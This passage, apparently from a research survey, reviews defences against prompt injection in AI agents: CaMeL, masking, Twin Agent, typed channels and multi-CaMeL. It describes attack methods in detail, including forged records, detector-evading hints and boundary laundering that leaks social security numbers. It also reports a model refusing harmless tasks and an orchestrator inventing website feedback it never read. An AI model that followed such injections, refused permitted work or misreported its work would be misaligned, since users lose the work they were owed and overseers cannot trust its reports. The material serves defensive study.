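Another option is to replace clicks with function calls. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of named functions for each test website so that their planner could write an ordinary program, as in CaMeL. Their agent, Baya, completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 66.7% for an undivided agent that could use both the browser and the functions. None of the WASP attacks succeeded. However, someone has to write and maintain the functions for every site, which Chow and colleagues did by hand.

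### Forged records

A reading agent can also misidentify who wrote the text it reads. An email tool, for example, returns a record in which the mail service fills in the sender and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks to a model like the end of one record and the start of another, with a sender of the attacker's choice. The model may then read a stranger's single email as two, the second from the user's manager, even though a program that parses the record correctly would find only one.

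Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide what a model receives into instructions, trusted data such as the sender field, and untrusted data such as the body. A successful data injection makes the model behave as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data, rather than part of the instructions as in an instruction injection. The model continues with the user's task and has no new command to refuse, so training it to ignore commands in tool output does not address the problem.

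The imitation can work without being exact. Programmers prevent SQL injection partly by altering the characters that a database would treat as structure. A language model may still treat the altered characters as structure, and in some tests even quite different symbols worked.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six products:

- In the browser agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, a forged page element in a product review could make the agent press "Buy Now" when it was trying to open more reviews.
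- In the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment could appear to come from a project's maintainer, and the agent would run the command it recommended. In another version, a forged record of a code review made the agent merge code that it had never examined.

Most of these agents asked the user for approval first, but the requests were little help. Claude in Chrome did not say which element it was about to click, and the coding agents justified their actions with the forged facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The browser attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't predict.

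In six models from 2025, tested outside an agent, attacks using forged records succeeded 31 to 43% of the time in JSON data and 33 to 100% in descriptions of web pages. The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Method | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A detector screens incoming text | 50.0% |
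| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether each action fits the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One agent plans and others carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Field names carry an unpredictable suffix | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | The dual LLM pattern | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Provenance and policy checks | 23.1% |
| Progent | Software applies model-written rules to tool calls | 22.2% |
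| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks information that leaks through branches | 0% |

AgentDojo's own injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because those instructions date from 2024 and developers have had time to train against them. Even so, the model clearly resists one type of injection and often fails to resist another.

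The dual LLM pattern halved the attack success rate. In the remaining cases, the reading agent extracted the forged value, and the program used it as planned. CaMeL's normal policies should have caught more of these, but Choi and colleagues found an implementation error that removed the label from values the reading agent extracted from untrusted data. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Part of that loss probably came from an extra policy the researchers had added to restrict untrusted data in the final answer to the user as well.

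Randomisation and sanitisation are two simpler remedies. Randomisation makes genuine field names unpredictable, and it kept utility at 83.3%. It works when the attacker has to imitate a particular field, but fails when the agent adds up a whole list, because a forged payment can still enter the total. Sanitisation removes any character that might look like structure. It stopped most attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on the JSON tasks fell from over 80% to about 70%.

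More broadly, they recommend separating trusted from untrusted data, and instructions from data. In many cases ordinary code could do this, for instance by reading the sender directly from its field. The forgery works because the software combines both fields into one text and leaves the model to separate them.

### Masking what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies that separation to web pages. The acting agent sees the page's layout, menus and buttons, but software replaces every review, comment, username and advertisement with a labelled placeholder. Unlike Foerster's planner, this agent can look at the page after each step and change its plan.

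The acting agent learns about a hidden element by sending the reading agent the element's label, a question and an answer type. The permitted types are yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from at most ten options that the acting agent supplies. The software discards the reading agent's reasoning, rejects any answer of the wrong type and allows up to five questions per element. Even a choice from ten options gives an attacker only a little over three bits of influence, which is far too little to convey a sentence.

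No text or image from a masked element can enter the acting agent's context, even if the attacker completely controls the reading agent. This guarantee requires an honest site owner, a site with no bug that lets a stranger's text escape its element, and correct labels for everything strangers can write. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also write the rules from a page's structure with the text removed. It missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, a code-sharing site.

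The original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them. The new task forced the agent to read the text containing the injection, because it had to post one comment if a GitLab issue mentioned critical data loss and a different one otherwise. The researchers also gave the malicious issues more plausible titles and had a second model revise failed attacks for up to five rounds using the agent's reasoning.

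| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the prompt | 8% |
| Masking, with one element wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |
| Masking | 0% |

The test used only 12 attack goals, so the design gives more reason than the test to trust the result of zero. The mislabelled element matters more in practice, because one wrong label removed the guarantee and left the system with about as much protection as the warning gave.

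Masking reduced utility only slightly on ten websites that the researchers built themselves, and the median cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%. On GitLab, tasks that needed a stranger's exact words, such as a contributor's name, became impossible until the researchers let users approve free-text answers. That exception is safe only if the user notices any injection. In later tests by Chow and colleagues, the masked agent took 469 seconds per task on GitLab, while undivided agents took 60 to 87 seconds across a wider range of sites. Baya also completed 17.6 percentage points more of the GitLab tasks than the masked agent.

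### Permitted actions and false facts

Masking still lets an attacker supply a false value of the right type. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project. Project names are masked, so the acting agent asks the reading agent whether each project has the right name, and stops at the first yes. If the attacker has planted a project in the list and can make the reading agent answer yes, the acting agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues found this by having a model play an attacker who controls every answer. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

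Attacks on totals are harder, because the reading agent examines each review separately. One malicious review among 20 can change only its own verdict, so the attacker has to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

The same limit applies to all these designs. Let *P* be the approved plan, *v* the values it takes from untrusted content, and *V* the set of values that the software accepts. The software can guarantee that

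the action taken is *P*(*v*) for some *v* in *V*

but within *V*, the attacker may choose *v*. Restricted types, constraints on requests and provenance rules all make *V* smaller, and if *V* contains only values that lead to acceptable actions, the attacker gains nothing. None of these measures shows that *v* is true. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem, which they call outcome manipulation, from what Baya protects against.

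An attacker may not need to fool a model. If the user wants headphones with at least 30 hours of battery life, a dishonest seller can falsely list 40. The reading agent copies the number correctly, the answer has the right type, its provenance is accurate, and the system buys the headphones as planned.

A developer can instead require the critical value to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as the user or the shop's own records, but the software can't always access such a source. In an example from Zingrillo and colleagues, a checkout request lists the items but not the total, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement may show a different one.

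## Twin Agent: a coding agent that receives only short hints

An agent that fixes software bugs can't write its whole plan in advance, as CaMeL's planner does, because each command depends on the result of the last, such as the text of a file or the outcome of a test. It also needs the information in the bug report, which anyone can write on a public project.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data contained. By their classification, all but 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data independent, so most of the benchmark suits planning in advance. Bug fixing is much harder to plan in advance, and Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for this kind of work. Its acting agent reads and edits the code and can change its plan at any point, but it never opens the bug report and learns about it only through short hints from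 a reading agent.

### Sending only what is missing

The two agents have almost identical instructions and share a history of every command so far and its output. Only the reading agent also sees the bug report. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The reading agent works out which command it would run next.
2. It judges whether the acting agent could choose the same command without the report. If so, it sends no hint.
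3. Otherwise it writes a hint of at most 100 characters, which should state a fact from the report.
4. Software cuts or blocks any hint that is too long. A detector, which is another call to a language model, blocks hints that look like injections.
5. The acting agent reads the hint, if there is one, and chooses the next command.

The idea comes from video compression, where the receiver predicts the next frame from the previous ones and the sender transmits only the difference. The acting agent can likewise work out much of what to do from the code, so a hint only has to supply what is missing, such as which function crashes.

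In symbols, let *c* be the shared history, *r* the bug report and *m* the hint. An undivided agent would choose its next action with probabilities π(· | *c*, *r*), and the acting agent chooses with probabilities π(· | *c*, *m*). The reading agent should find the hint that minimises

*D*( π(· | *c*, *r*), π(· | *c*, *m*) ), subject to length(*m*) ≤ *B*

where *D* measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and *B* is the hint budget in characters.

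Software enforces only the budget. The rest is a request in the reading agent's prompt, and that request makes sense only if the report contains no injection. An undivided agent will often obey an injection, so a hint that led the acting agent to the same action would reproduce the attack. Security therefore has to come from the budget, the detector and the acting agent's resistance. To strengthen that resistance, the acting agent's prompt tells it to treat hints as untrusted background and to make only changes that the code justifies.

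### Numbers and fixed choices instead of sentences

Some of the same researchers also built a stricter channel, described in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025). It converts untrusted content into yes-or-no values, numbers, choices from fixed lists, and combinations of these. None of its named fields holds free text, whereas some of those in Cheng and Tsao's JSON summary did.

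For bug fixing, the reading agent investigates the report in its own copy of the project's files. It passes on a bug category, an estimate of how extensive the repair will be, and a list of suspicious places in the code. The list gives each place a file number, a first line, a last line and a role, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior". Software turns the file number back into a file name.

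A planner takes these values and a clean copy of the code and writes three possible repair plans. Another model, which has seen the bug report, compares the plans but returns only the number of the best one. The acting agent then receives the chosen plan and the original values, and repairs a second clean copy.

No sentence from the bug report can reach the acting agent by this route. Jacob and colleagues overstate the protection when they conclude that the resulting patch is guaranteed to be safe. An attacker who controls the reading agent could point to the code that checks passwords and choose the category "incorrect conditional logic". The acting agent might then try to fix a check that already worked. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that misleading values can still cause harm, but regard this as arguably distinct from prompt injection.

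The same method suits simpler tasks well. A shopping agent can receive two scores for each product review, one for how far the review supports buying the product and one for its relevance. Because the software passes on the median of each score, a single malicious review has little influence when there are many honest ones. A calendar agent can receive a list of time slots that the other person has proposed. In tests with GPT-4o, neither agent lost any utility:

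| Task | Utility, undivided | Utility, typed channel | Attack success, undivided | Attack success, typed channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |

The calendar agent also needs a description of the meeting, which can't be a number, so software copies it into the calendar entry without showing it to the acting agent. As in the dual LLM pattern, an attacker can still decide what the entry says. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also shows this weakness in a formal model.

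### How much an attacker can send

Capacity is one way to compare these channels. If a channel can carry *N* different messages, each message conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so a hint of 100 such characters has 95¹⁰⁰ possible values and a capacity of 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

| Message | Possible values | Capacity |
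|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Choice from the 52 bug categories | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| Choice from *k* options | *k* | log₂ *k* bits |
| Hint of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| Hint of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The last two figures would be higher if the software also accepted accented letters, other scripts and emoji.

Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* calls the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs "contamination". A channel's capacity limits how much contamination can pass through it. FIDES includes a value's type in its security label so that policies can take capacity into account. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text.

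But a count of bits leaves out how the acting agent interprets the message. The typed channel is safer than a short hint even when it carries more bits, because the acting agent receives line numbers and has no reason to decode them into a sentence. A hint is in English, so the agent can follow it directly. Suppose a project has 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each. One suspicious place in the typed channel then carries about 32 bits: 10 for the file, 3 for its role and 19 for the first and last lines. The reading agent decides how many places to list, and 21 of them can carry more than a 100-character hint.

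As with masked web pages, limiting an answer to a few bits doesn't make it true. One bit can't contain an instruction to send money, but it can be a false "yes" to "Has the manager approved this payment?" A false answer does less harm for an email agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The reading agent sorts an email into one of a few known categories, and the program treats the category as trusted and uses it as the subject line of an acknowledgement. An attacker who changes the category only gets a reply with the wrong subject.

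### The cost in completed tasks

Both research groups tested bug fixing with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 problems from public software projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. They left out feature requests and added an injection to each remaining bug report. Jacob and colleagues used an instruction to create an unrelated file. Hu and colleagues used two instructions, one to write a code into a file and the other to delete a file.

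| Test | Design | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 232 bugs | Undivided agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 232 bugs | Two agents with no channel | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 232 bugs | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Jacob and colleagues, 180 bugs | Undivided agent | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues, 180 bugs | Typed channel | 45.0% | 0% |

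With no channel, the acting agent scored zero, as expected, because it doesn't know which bug to fix. The typed channel preserved about two thirds of the undivided agent's performance, and short hints preserved all of it. The scores of 45.0% and 62.5% are not directly comparable because the two sets of bugs differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Jacob and colleagues attribute their loss to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. A file number and a category can show where to look, but not what the user expected the program to do.

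Twin Agent led the undivided agent by three bugs out of 232. Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter, cleaner context may help the model, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Nearly every attack worked on the undivided agents, even though GPT-5.2 resisted almost all of AgentDojo's standard injections in the test by Choi and colleagues. One likely reason is that a coding agent receives the bug report as a description of its job, so an extra request looks like part of the job. These baselines therefore overstate the risk for an agent that can tell the user's request apart from outside text.

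On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undivided agent. The attack success rate was 41.5% for the undivided agent and 0.1% for Twin Agent. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of tasks. Hu and colleagues had lowered the limit on retries by CaMeL's planner from ten to three to save computing time, and they note that the original paper reported about 35%. CaMeL's completion rate also depends heavily on the planner. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks (51%) in Nikolaou and colleagues' test.

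Twin Agent's average hides a large drop in one environment:

| Environment | Tasks completed, undivided | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, undivided | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 65.0% | 67.5% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 66.7% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Travel | 40.0% | 55.0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% |

On Slack, Twin Agent completed 14 of the 21 tasks, compared with 19 for the undivided agent. Slack's many data-dependent tasks can't fully explain the drop, because banking has almost the same share of them and utility rose there. Perhaps some Slack tasks need the exact wording of messages or web pages that don't fit into 200 characters.

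A third benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, produced a few more failures. Hu and colleagues chose 60 of its customer management and finance tasks. Twin Agent reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A rate of 3.3% means two attacks succeeded. The attacks came from a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the hint channel. Utility stayed at 95.0% with GPT-5.2 and fell from 96.7% to 93.3% with Gemini.

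The second agent roughly doubled the running cost of bug fixing at limits of 50 and 100 characters. Hu and colleagues also tested limits up to 200 characters, and then no limit. Longer hints led to more fixed bugs but also to more successful attacks. They measured utility on only 20 bugs, so each bug counts for five percentage points, and the results support the general trend much better than any particular limit.

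The researchers also checked whether the hints worked as intended by having a language model compare the acting agent's steps with those of an undivided agent on the same bug. In the four examples they show, the acting agent took similar steps when it received hints, but strayed and failed to find the bug without them.

### An attack aimed at both agents

An attacker who knows the design needs a hint that will mislead the acting agent and a way to make the reading agent send it. Hu and colleagues tested both parts of this attack separately and then together.

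To attack through the hint, they used PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly proposes an attack and revises it based on the target's response. They gave the attacking model the detector's instructions and the 100-character limit. Ten searches of 100 rounds for each of the two goals produced 20 hints. None made the acting agent carry out the attacker's goal in its next command.

To get the hints sent, the researchers added text to the bug report telling the reading agent to copy a given line exactly, which it did in 100% of trials. The reading agent gave no protection against this attack, so any protection had to come from the stages after it.

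They then combined the two parts and let each of the 232 tasks run to the end:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The detector blocked every malicious hint | 175 |
| A malicious hint got through, but the attack failed | 46 |
| The acting agent carried out the attacker's goal | 11 |

The overall attack success rate was 4.7%. Most of the protection came from the detector. When it let a hint through, the attack succeeded about one time in five. The detector is itself a language model, so it cannot guarantee protection.

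In a run where the defence failed, described by Hu and colleagues, the hint claimed that a file wouldn't load because a certain piece of text was missing from the end, but didn't order the acting agent to add it. The agent inspected the project, looked for the file and searched for any test or rule that required the text. It found no other mention of the text, but eventually added it anyway. The channel is meant to carry information about bugs, so a false statement about a bug looks like a legitimate hint. The attack also took several steps, which explains how it could succeed even though the test of a single command had shown a success rate of zero.

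None of the 11 failures recurred in the 55 reruns. Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack's successes were partly random, which seems right, but the reruns don't show that the risk is below 4.7%. If every task had a 4.7% chance of failure on every run, 55 reruns would produce no failures about 7% of the time. A new run of all 232 tasks would then probably produce around 11 failures again, mostly in different tasks, and an attacker who could file many bug reports would have an even chance of at least one success after about 15.

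The researchers suggest improving the detector or running each task several times and taking a majority vote. If failures were independent, a vote over three runs would fail about 0.7% of the time. But three runs would take three times as much computation, and failures may not be independent, since a more convincing hint could mislead several runs.

### Short injections and trusted code

Twin Agent depends on the assumption that it is hard to find a short injection that both evades the detector and misleads the acting agent. Hu and colleagues argue that attacks on recent models tend to need long texts that gradually persuade the model. This fits the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, in which each additional sentence can raise the odds of bad behaviour. A limit of 100 characters leaves room for about one sentence.

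However, the limit applies to each hint, and the reading agent can send a new hint at every step. Over 40 steps, the acting agent could receive 4,000 characters, enough for a long email. The reading agent's prompt tells it not to repeat earlier hints, but an agent that copies whatever an attacker asks is unlikely to follow that rule. An attacker could also spread a false story over several hints, each harmless by itself. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues did not search for such attacks. They optimised each hint only for its effect on the next command, so 4.7% is probably too low for an attacker who plans across a whole run. Software could also limit the total number of characters, but the reading agent might then run out of hints during a long repair.

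Hu and colleagues describe Twin Agent as secure by design, but also state that it has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks could defeat it. The software ensures that the bug report can influence the acting agent only through hints of limited length, but not that a hint is true or harmless, or that the acting agent will ignore a bad one. Because the acting agent can run any shell command, following a bad hint can do much more damage than writing a code into a file.

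The limit on length applies only to the bug report. The acting agent reads the project's source code directly and in full, so the design has to treat that code as trusted. This is reasonable for a company's private project but less so for a public one, where strangers contribute code and a file may include comments or test data that no maintainer has read closely. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) includes a case in which an injection in a source file makes a coding agent change a setting and then run a command that its security software would otherwise have blocked. In Twin Agent, such an injection would reach the acting agent directly, bypassing the reading agent, the detector and the hint budget. Hiding the files that strangers have edited would prevent this, but the acting agent could then no longer repair them.

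## Chained agents: when individually secured agents form an insecure system

CaMeL and Twin Agent each protect a single acting agent. Many applications have several agents, led by an orchestrator that splits the user's request into subtasks and hands each one to a specialised sub-agent. The sub-agent treats the message containing its subtask as a request from its user. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on every agent in such a system and found that an injection could still succeed, because text that one agent had handled as untrusted data reached the next agent as an instruction.

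### A database entry that becomes a request

In the demonstration, the user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Three agents handle the request, each a complete CaMeL system with its own planner, reading agent and interpreter. All three run GPT-5.2 without policies. The applicant database contains an attacker's instruction to email the details to an outside address.

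In simplified form, the orchestrator's planner writes this program:

```
applicants = database_agent("Fetch the applicants' details")
summary = ask_reading_agent("Summarise these details", applicants)
notification_agent("Slack this to Julie: " + summary)
```

| Agent | Tools | What its planner reads | Change to its plan under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The other two agents | The user's request | None |
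| Database agent | `query_sql` | The orchestrator's request for the details | None |
| Notification agent | `send_slack_message`, `send_email` | The orchestrator's message, including the summary | An extra email to the attacker |

The last line of the program joins the summary to the orchestrator's own text. The notification agent's planner treats the combined text as its user's request, finds an instruction to send an email, and includes a call that sends it in its program. The interpreter runs the call because it is part of the plan.

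Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, where untrusted data passes from one agent to another and the receiving agent mistakes it for a trusted instruction. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from the database, but the notification agent received only the text.

The tools in this example are already well separated. The database agent can't send anything, and the notification agent can't open the database. But the message between the agents remains open to attack, as in Cheng and Tsao's email assistant.

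### Why the guarantees do not add up

In software security, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths its policy permits. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt this idea to tool calls. They define a control-flow plan as a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent or a system of agents has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select a branch of the plan but can't add one.

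A single CaMeL agent has this property if its request is trustworthy. The planner turns a request *q* into a plan *f*(*q*), and nothing the agent reads while carrying out the plan can change it. But in the example, the notification agent's *q* contains text from the database, so the attacker can influence *f*(*q*) before the agent starts work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider systems arranged as a tree, in which each sub-agent takes requests from one parent. Their claim is that if such a system has at least two agents, and any tool in it returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity even when every agent has it individually. The proof relies on an expressivity assumption, which says that the agents are flexible enough to do two ordinary things:

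1. For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call one and then use the result in a call to the other. The two may be the same tool, and either may be a sub-agent.

Suppose an agent *A* has a tool that returns untrusted data. If *A* has a sub-agent, some request makes *A* call the tool and put the result in its message to the sub-agent. If *A* has no sub-agent, it must have a parent, and some request makes the parent ask *A* for the tool's output and then call *A* again with a message that contains it. Either way, an agent receives a request that depends on untrusted data, so its plan can depend on that data. An orchestrator with a single sub-agent is therefore enough to lose the guarantee.

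The proof shows that such a request exists but does not establish how often users make one. It also counts harmless cases, such as an orchestrator that reads a customer's name in an email and asks a sub-agent to look up that customer. Its last step shows that a plan may depend on the injected text, but a well-trained planner might ignore that text. The result rules out a guarantee of security but does not predict how often attacks succeed.

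*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes the same problem for security controls in general. Each control assumes something about its input and guarantees something about its output, and a chain is safe only if each control's guarantees satisfy the next control's assumptions. CaMeL assumes that the request it receives is trusted, but an orchestrator running CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the messages it sends can be trusted. The paper's tests used 2,560 generated attacks covering 128 classes of fault. The full set of controls prevented every harmful effect, while incomplete combinations failed on at least 4 classes and in some cases all 128.

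### Separate fields for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a sub-agent two fields. The orchestrator's last line becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Slack the content to the recipient",
    variables={"recipient": "Julie", "content": summary})
```

The sub-agent's planner reads only the message. It writes a program that fetches the variables at runtime with the `get_variable` tool, so their contents never enter the planner's context. In a legitimate run, the orchestrator obtained a list of 12 sensors on a cooling machine from one sub-agent. It passed the list to another sub-agent as a variable and asked in the message which sensors could help detect an overheating compressor.

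The planner's prompt tells it to put tool results in the variables field, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner obeying. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- The message may not depend on the output of any tool.
- Values in the variables field keep their provenance and permissions when they cross to another agent.

The rule about messages stops an agent from using a tool's result in the instructions it gives a sub-agent, which is an ability the proof relied on. The orchestrator's plan, including the messages in it, depends only on trusted information. Each sub-agent's plan therefore does too, and the same reasoning applies further down the tree. Replacing every call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan gives one plan for the whole system, and untrusted data cannot add anything to it.

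This result doesn't depend on the provenance rule, which lets a policy in one agent check a value that entered the system several agents earlier. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without policies, so their experiments measure only control-flow integrity.

Without policies, an attacker can still choose values. In one example, the user asks the system to look at Dora's and Eve's websites, invite Dora to a Slack workspace and send both of them feedback. When CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, an injection on the websites reached the Slack agent in the orchestrator's message, and the Slack agent sent a malicious link to a third person. Multi-CaMeL resisted a similar injection. But its orchestrator took Dora's email address from her website, and the Slack agent invited that address. Anyone who could edit the page could have substituted their own address and received the invitation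 without changing any plan.

Branch steering also remains possible, because a tool's result may determine which of two prepared messages a sub-agent receives. LLMbda's noninterference would rule this out.

The guarantee also holds only if the interpreter detects every dependency on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking of branches, so Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation may fail to enforce the rule about messages in some cases. Multi-CaMeL does avoid the leak through retries, because it never retries a failed program.

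Finally, the argument applies only to trees of agents. If two parents shared a sub-agent, the software could start a fresh session for each, but the sub-agent could not keep any history from earlier sessions, because it might contain untrusted text. Agents that message each other as equals, or communicate through shared memory, may have no single root whose request is trusted and no clear call at which to separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these designs to future work.

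### Tools divided by subject

To measure how often boundary laundering happens, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which rebuilds AgentDojo's four environments with an orchestrator and two to four sub-agents in each. They grouped the tools by similarity:

| Sub-agent | What it reads | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Emails | Send and delete emails |
| Drive | Shared files | Create, share and delete files |
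| Transactions | Balance and payment history | Send and schedule payments |
| Slack | Messages | Send messages, manage channels and members |
| Web | Web pages | Post web pages |
| Files (in banking) | Files on disk | Nothing |

This divides the tools by subject, whereas tool partitioning divides them by trust. An injected email reaches an agent that can already send email, so an attacker who wants to send one doesn't need a second agent. Of the benchmark's 12 sub-agents, only the banking agent that reads files has no tools that can change anything.

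The tests used 949 pairs of a user task and an attack for each model. The "no CaMeL" column shows how a system performs when several agents share the tools but most of them can both read and act.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
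| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

More than a third of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, so dividing the tools by subject did not secure it. The experiment does not show whether the division helped at all, because it did not include attacks on an undivided agent. Without CaMeL, no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness.

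With CaMeL on each agent, the percentages correspond to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all through boundary laundering. The number is small partly because the attacks were not written for this design. An attack succeeds only if the orchestrator copies the injected text into a message and that message reaches a sub-agent with the tool the attacker needs. Some runs may also have failed before that point, since GPT-4.1 completed only 38.1% of legitimate tasks in this configuration.

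No adaptive attacker tested multi-CaMeL either. Its result of zero is better supported, though, because the rule about messages applies to any wording, as long as the interpreter tracks where the text came from.

### The cost of fixing every plan in advance

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment, and a language model judges the results. They excluded 29 of the 141 tasks because the data they needed did not exist.

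| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL itself accounts for most of the loss, 21.6 percentage points on average. The separate fields add another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this additional loss modest and note that the confidence intervals overlap for every model, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points, and if the two runs were independent samples, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

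They also report that stronger models tend to lose less. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern well, losing 8 points in total, but Claude Fable 5, the best model without CaMeL, lost more than 20.

On MultiAgentDojo, the separate fields reduced task completion more. GPT-4.1 completed 38.1% of tasks with CaMeL on each agent but 24.7% with multi-CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 42.3% to 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 from 73.2% to 66.0%. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

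Most failures happened because a task needed a step the planner had not foreseen. Others went unnoticed during the run. In AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data.

A related problem is that a success rate can hide made-up feedback. In the run with Dora's website, the orchestrator's planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the feedback before any agent had opened either site. It praised Dora's "clean design" and called Eve's posts engaging, and the system sent both messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues count this task as completed.

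### Attacks that use the user's own access

Earlier attacks on orchestrated systems exploited the same trust between agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building such systems. Content that one agent read could redirect the orchestrator, so that another agent ran the attacker's code. The agents acted as confused deputies, because each passed on the request as if it were legitimate. Older injection templates that did not target coordination between agents almost never worked. The models date from 2024, so the result is now useful mainly for identifying this attack route.

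Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, added a standard safeguard, access control. Their system has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers, and the database agent can open the private table only when a user with the necessary rights is asking. The attacker has no such rights but can write in a text field of the public table. The attack then runs as follows:

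1. A user with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department someone works in.
2. The database agent reads the attacker's text in the public table and fetches the social security numbers.
3. Its answer persuades the orchestrator to have the numbers sent to an outside address.
4. The notification agent sends them.

The access control works correctly throughout, because it checks who is using the system, not whose instruction led to the query.

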